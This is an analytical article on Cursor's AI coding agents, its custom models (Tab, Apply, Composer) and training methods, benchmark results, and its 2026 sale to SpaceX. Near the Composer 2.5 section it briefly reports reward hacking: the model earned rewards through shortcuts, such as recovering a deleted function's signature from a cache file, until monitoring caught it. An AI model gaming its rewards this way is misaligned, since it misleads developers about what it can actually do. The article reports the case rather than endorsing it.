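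Agents at OpenAI succeeded about half the time on tasks roughly a tenth as long as METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap arises because the people METR timed were usually new to each task and took longer than someone who knew the code would. METR's tasks also came with full instructions, while a task at work may depend on a conversation from last week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) found a wider gap at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those in OpenAI's data. He relied on estimates from general benchmark scores, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

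In September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures doubled in seven months, but they also show how far an agent that can sometimes do such a task may be from one that usually does.

### Running and inspecting software

Programmers don't usually get software right without running it, clicking around and reading the logs. Truell said an agent that could write correct software without these checks would be "way superhuman". An ordinary agent therefore had to learn to use a computer and engineers' monitoring tools.

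This had become a standard part of Cursor by late 2026. Its cloud agents ran programs on their own computers, and a Project could watch logs and handle bug reports after a feature shipped. In September the company released a bot called Rollouts. Lalkaka writes in *Bots for the last mile* that it monitors a change as it goes live, flags anything that gets worse and acts to restore a healthy state.

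Agents are best at noticing faults that leave a record. If the shop's refund page crashes, the logs will contain an error, but they will look normal if the program counts the 30 days from the wrong date.

### Finishing a task and getting it accepted

A test can show that an agent finished a task, but not whether a company can use the result without anyone reading it. Checking that work can slow developers down, as METR's first trial of AI tools showed. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, and when they could, they mostly used Cursor. They took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their time reading and correcting code they did not keep.

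That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported newer data in which AI cut task times by about 18% for developers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks best suited to it out of the experiment.

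People still turned down a lot of agents' work, according to Cursor's own figures. In June 2026, about a third of one-message conversations with a cloud agent led to a pull request, and users merged 67% of those requests. Over four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns led to a pull request, and users merged 59% of those. If each conversation produced at most one pull request, about 22% of the short conversations and at least 47% of the long ones ended in a merged pull request.

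This fits Truell's advice to specify and review in small steps but doesn't prove it right, because people give up on conversations that start badly. People may also have had to read or fix the code before it was merged. One of Lin's other experiments replaced the framework behind Cursor's own interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 over three weeks. It passed the company's early automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review".

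Cursor came closest to dropping code review when the work was repetitive. Lindh described engineers who checked each change in a migration closely at first, then less as the fixes held up. One engineer's Project for keeping the interface consistent was on track to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day, with a person checking only where needed. Such work suits agents because every change resembles the last. If the first 50 are good, an engineer has some reason to trust the next 50, but a new feature has no such record to go on.

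### Truell's dates

Truell's statements about time sound inconsistent until one looks at what each was about.

| Date | Statement | Time given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | People start to move away from code | "The next year", in Rachitsky's words |
| May 2025 | AI matures | "Many decades" |
| June 2025 | Autocomplete and agents each become about ten times as useful | Six months to a year |
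| June 2025 | A new way to build software becomes possible | 5 to 10 years |
| February 2026 | Cloud agents do most development work | One year |

Truell answered "Yep" to the first of these before describing the path, which is thin evidence for a forecast. The others can all be true. A new way of programming could arrive by 2035 while AI went on improving for decades, much as people were using the web long before it stopped changing. But the range is so wide that almost any pace of progress would fit some part of it.

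Truell's essay *The third era of AI software development*, published on 26 February 2026, describes autocomplete as the first era and directing an agent message by message as the second. In the third, fleets of agents work on their own for longer, and he expected them to do the great majority of development work within a year. According to Cursor's figures in InfoQ (2026), autocomplete had 2.5 times as many users as agents in March 2025, but a year later agents had twice as many users as autocomplete. Cursor also reported that cloud agents wrote 35% of the pull requests its own engineers merged. Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era* treated this change as evidence for a view already common in Silicon Valley, that "the IDE is Dead".

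The user counts show how many people try agents, but they are weak evidence of how much of the work agents do. The 35% figure is a better measure of that, but it comes from a company whose staff build the agents and have good reason to use them.

Truell gave Tan a more specific estimate. He said that once the tools matured, professionals might rely on them from start to finish for 25% to 30% of their work, "without really looking at things". Cursor passed that share within nine months if every merged pull request from a cloud agent counts, but its published figures don't show how close it came if only those that nobody needed to check count. The one-year forecast runs until February 2027.

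## Why did Cursor train its own models, and did they keep it ahead?

Cursor's founders had not planned to train any models. They knew from their work on mechanical design how much training from scratch costs, and Truell saw little point in paying to copy what other companies had built. Existing models could also do plenty for programmers that nobody had yet turned into a good tool. Yet Truell said about 33 minutes into the interview on Lenny's Podcast that "every magic moment in Cursor involves a custom model in some way".

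Cursor's team found one job where using the big foundation models made no sense, trained a model for it, and moved on to another when that worked. Truell's rule was to leave alone whatever the foundation models did well and work on their weaknesses.

### One edit in 2025

Suppose the shop from the refund example wants its fee to be 15% for opened electronics and zero for opened books. A programmer types this request into Cursor.

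A search model looks through the codebase for the relevant parts, such as the refund function and the list of product categories. Truell compared it to a miniature Google search for one codebase. A foundation model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, then reads that code and works out the change. It writes only a rough sketch, perhaps the new lines of the refund function and a note that the rest is unchanged. Large models are slow and expensive per token, so a short sketch saves time and money.

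A small, fast model called Apply then turns the sketch into a full diff, which is harder than it sounds. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, an earlier interview with all four founders, Aman Sanger said that foundation models made silly mistakes when writing diffs themselves, such as miscounting the lines in a large file. Simple matching rules did no better, failing at least 40% of the time by his estimate.

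Once the programmer accepts the diff, every part of the program that calls the refund function must change to pass it the product's category. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, proposes these edits one after another, without a foundation model. It has to respond within 300 milliseconds and revise its prediction at every keystroke, and a large model would be far too slow and expensive for that. Tab also has to predict the next diff from a series of recent ones, including what to delete, whereas most language models learn to continue a text.

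Sanger said that Tab met the time limit partly by using a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. This suits Tab because it reads a lot of code but writes very little. Cursor also stored the model's calculations for unchanged text, so that Tab did not have to process the whole prompt again after each keystroke.

For most of these jobs, Cursor took an open model, one whose parameters are public, and trained it further. Sometimes it worked with the makers of closed models to tune their models. Truell did not much care whether he could inspect a model's parameters, as long as he could train it.

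### Why code is easier to predict

Truell said the next 5 to 30 minutes of a programmer's work are sometimes entirely predictable to someone looking over their shoulder. Email programs can finish a phrase, but they can rarely predict what the writer wants to say next.

Sanger put this in terms of bits per byte, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A character that the model gave a 50% chance counts as one bit, and one that it gave a 99% chance counts as about a seventieth of a bit. Code scores lower than prose on this measure, and Sanger thought the difference was probably larger for edits to existing code. The programmer has to decide the fee for books, but passing the product's category to the refund function in six other places adds no new information, and Tab was meant to remove that kind of typing.

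The same predictability makes Apply fast. A language model normally needs a full pass through the model to write each token, but it can check a whole run of proposed tokens in one pass. That pass often takes little longer than writing a single token, because the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. In ordinary speculative decoding, a smaller model proposes the run. Cursor used chunks of the original file instead, because most of an edited file is unchanged. Where Apply's prediction differed from the original, it wrote new tokens one at a time until its output matched the old file again, then went back to checking chunks.

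If three lines change in a 400-line file of about 4,000 tokens, rewriting the file token by token takes about 4,000 passes. If the model instead checks the old text in chunks of 100 tokens, that takes about 40 passes, plus about 30 to write the new lines and a few more to find its place again. These numbers are invented, and the real speedup is smaller than the drop in passes because a checking pass takes somewhat longer, but it is still large. The programmer can also start reviewing the top of the file while the rest is arriving.

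### A market with a high ceiling

Rachitsky asked whether custom models gave Cursor a moat, or lasting protection from competitors. Truell doubted that anything would. He compared AI coding tools to search engines around 1999 and to personal computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, where companies could keep finding useful improvements to make for years. A rival could overtake even an entrenched company. Search engines also improved as more people used them, because their makers could learn from users' behaviour, and he thought the same was true of coding tools.

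Truell argued that established companies do well when a product soon stops improving and customers settle for the bundled one, or when switching is hard. But programmers could try several AI tools and keep the best. Microsoft also had its own problems. As he understood it, most of the people behind the first Copilot had moved on, and the many departments involved found it hard to coordinate.

About 43 minutes into the interview, Truell predicted that one company would make the general tool that builds almost all the world's software, while others held niches, such as one stage of development or one group of customers. He left open whether that company would be Cursor. Sceptics expected the market to resemble the one for code editors in the 2010s, which was fragmented and in which one company made money. Truell thought they had missed how much more there now was to build.

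This argument posed a problem for Cursor, because programmers who had switched easily from Copilot could just as easily leave for another product. And if useful research never runs out, the company that can pay for the most research has an advantage. Truell spoke of economies of scale in research and development. Anthropic and OpenAI had much bigger research budgets than Cursor, sold it the models it depended on, and could learn from users of their own coding agents.

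### Composer

Cursor's early models mostly did jobs its suppliers' models were bad at. This approach became harder as users moved from autocomplete to agents, because agents depend on the long reasoning that foundation models do best. In late 2025 Cursor released Composer, its first agentic coding model, which competed with its suppliers' models at the work they did best.

According to Cursor, Composer 1.5 scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold. Composer 2, released in March 2026, added continued pre-training, which trains an existing model further on a large body of data. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both steps in detail.

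The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The team trained it further, mostly on code. To check that this was worthwhile, they trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of extra pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code after the extra pre-training, the higher its reward was after reinforcement learning.

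For the reinforcement learning, the team ran Composer in a copy of Cursor, with the same tools and a duplicate of the company's servers. The model attempted each task several times and earned rewards for correct, concise and well-written code. Training then made it more likely to repeat the choices from its better attempts.

In training, Cursor's team compared the score of each attempt at a task with the group's average, but did not divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, as some training methods do. Dividing can penalise a slight flaw as heavily as a complete failure. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the failed attempt is 0.75 below it, and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.73. If all four attempts are correct but one has a slight flaw in style, so that they earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, dividing gives the flawed attempt −1.73 as well.

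They also subtracted a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns an attempt used, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty for each extra unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q). If, for illustration, *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, that penalty falls from 1 at the start to 0.1 once the model has used 99 units. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks without giving up on hard ones.

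Long tasks could overflow the context window, so Composer learned to summarise its own work and continue from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries too, which taught the model to keep the information it would need later.

### How good was Composer 2?

The team compared Composer with other models on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real coding sessions. Where the table has two figures, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second from the model's maker. For Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, however, the first figure comes from a public leaderboard.

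| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Since Moonshot did the original pre-training, the fairest measure of Cursor's contribution is how far Composer 2 improved on Kimi. It gained 25 points on CursorBench and about 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, depending on who measured Kimi's score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained almost nine points over Cursor's score for Kimi but less than one over Moonshot's.

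Specialised training should help most on the work it imitates, so a method that worked would be expected to produce the large gain on CursorBench. CursorBench tasks are also more like ordinary programming than those in SWE-bench. The typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. But Cursor chose the tasks, and Rush wrote in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company used the benchmark throughout training. Repeatedly choosing whatever raises one score tends to make that score overstate the model's ability, even if the model never trains on the test itself.

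GPT-5.4 still beat Composer 2 on all three benchmarks. Cursor's better argument was price, since Composer came close to the leading models at a much lower cost per task. Cursor compared its own cost of running Composer with the prices other companies charged for their models. That was the right comparison for Cursor, which had to pay those prices, but it doesn't show that Composer was more efficient.

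Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, on the same Kimi base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Composer sometimes found shortcuts that earned it rewards without teaching it to program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools.

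### Compute and the sale to SpaceX

Each of these steps took more computing power. In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, writing that it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". Elon Musk's SpaceX had merged with his AI company, xAI, in February and owned Colossus, one of the world's largest AI supercomputers.

SpaceX (2026) announced on 21 April that it could either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. On 16 June, days after its stock-market debut, it chose to buy. In *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes the deal as an exchange. Cursor would get computing power, and SpaceX would get the huge record of developers' edits and the suggestions they accepted that it needed to train a competitive coding model.

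Sacra also put Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20%, meaning that Cursor spent about $1.20 to provide the service for every dollar customers paid. At the $4 billion of annualised revenue in Sacra's account, that would be a loss of $800 million a year before research, office salaries and other expenses. Composer was cheap to run, but it evidently had not replaced enough of the expensive models Cursor was buying for its customers.

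The sale closed on 14 August 2026, and SpaceX paid entirely in shares. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) lists a purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future service. SpaceX was evidently willing to pay a great deal to keep the staff.

### From Composer to Grok

In May, Cursor had said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing power. This was probably Grok 4.5, which came out in July and was the first model the division trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). The founders had originally ruled out training from scratch, but they now had an owner that could afford it.

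Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. When the sale closed two days later, Cursor still listed Composer beside Grok on its website. But the company presented Grok 4.6, not a new Composer, as the early result of the merger, so the main effort had apparently moved to Grok.

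The sale gave Cursor computing power but endangered its supply of other companies' models. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not give it any new models before then. OpenAI wrote that Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI had other reasons to be unfriendly, since it sells a competing product and Musk had taken it to court that year in a $150 billion lawsuit, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) noted.

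The analyst firm IDC (2026) expected the loss to weaken Cursor and make it more dependent on Anthropic, another direct competitor. It also thought the market was underestimating Grok 4.6, which had gained meaningful use inside Cursor. OpenAI later extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Customers could still choose models from Anthropic and Google. Truell, by then a senior vice president in SpaceX's AI division, promised to keep investing in model choice. Ehsan pointed out that many developers had liked Cursor because it seemed neutral between models, and the new name makes that neutrality harder to believe.

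### Has one company won?

Cursor's revenue kept growing. Ehsan reports that Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's accounts between the closing of the sale and 30 September. At that pace, it would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, roughly 15 times its ARR in May 2025. Truell was right that AI coding tools would be a far bigger business than the old code editors.

Truell's forecast of a single winner had not come true by December 2026. When SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, Fortune (2026) described the purpose as giving SpaceX a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Most of these products aim to be the general tool he had in mind, and each belongs to a company with its own models.

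Cursor's revenue can't show which of these products was ahead. A fair ranking would need comparable figures for Claude Code and Codex, and even those would be hard to interpret, because a developer who runs Claude inside Cursor brings in revenue for both Cursor and Anthropic. Truell's forecast could still come true, since he gave no date. But easy switching, which he saw as an advantage for newcomers, also makes it harder for any one company to get far ahead, especially when programmers can use several tools at once.

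### What the sale says about custom models

One can read the sale as proof that Cursor's custom models worked. A company with a few hundred employees had turned an open model into one that nearly matched the best models on the kind of work its customers did. SpaceX already had a huge supercomputer and its own model, but still paid $60 billion for the product, the data and the people who knew how to train models on that data.

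The less flattering reading is that a product company could not stay ahead without a large laboratory's computing power, and I find it the more convincing explanation of why Cursor sold. Cursor itself named computing power as the bottleneck, it was reportedly losing money on each dollar of sales, and its best model rested on pre-training that Moonshot had paid for. Its suppliers were also its competitors. OpenAI's action within two weeks of the sale showed how much that could matter, although OpenAI might not have acted if Cursor had stayed independent.

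Neither reading allows for the possibility that $60 billion was a very good offer. Cursor might have survived for years by raising more money, charging more or sending more of its customers' work to Composer. The success of its custom models helps explain why SpaceX wanted the company at that price. But Tab and Apply had worked because they avoided competing with the large laboratories, and Composer could not avoid that competition.
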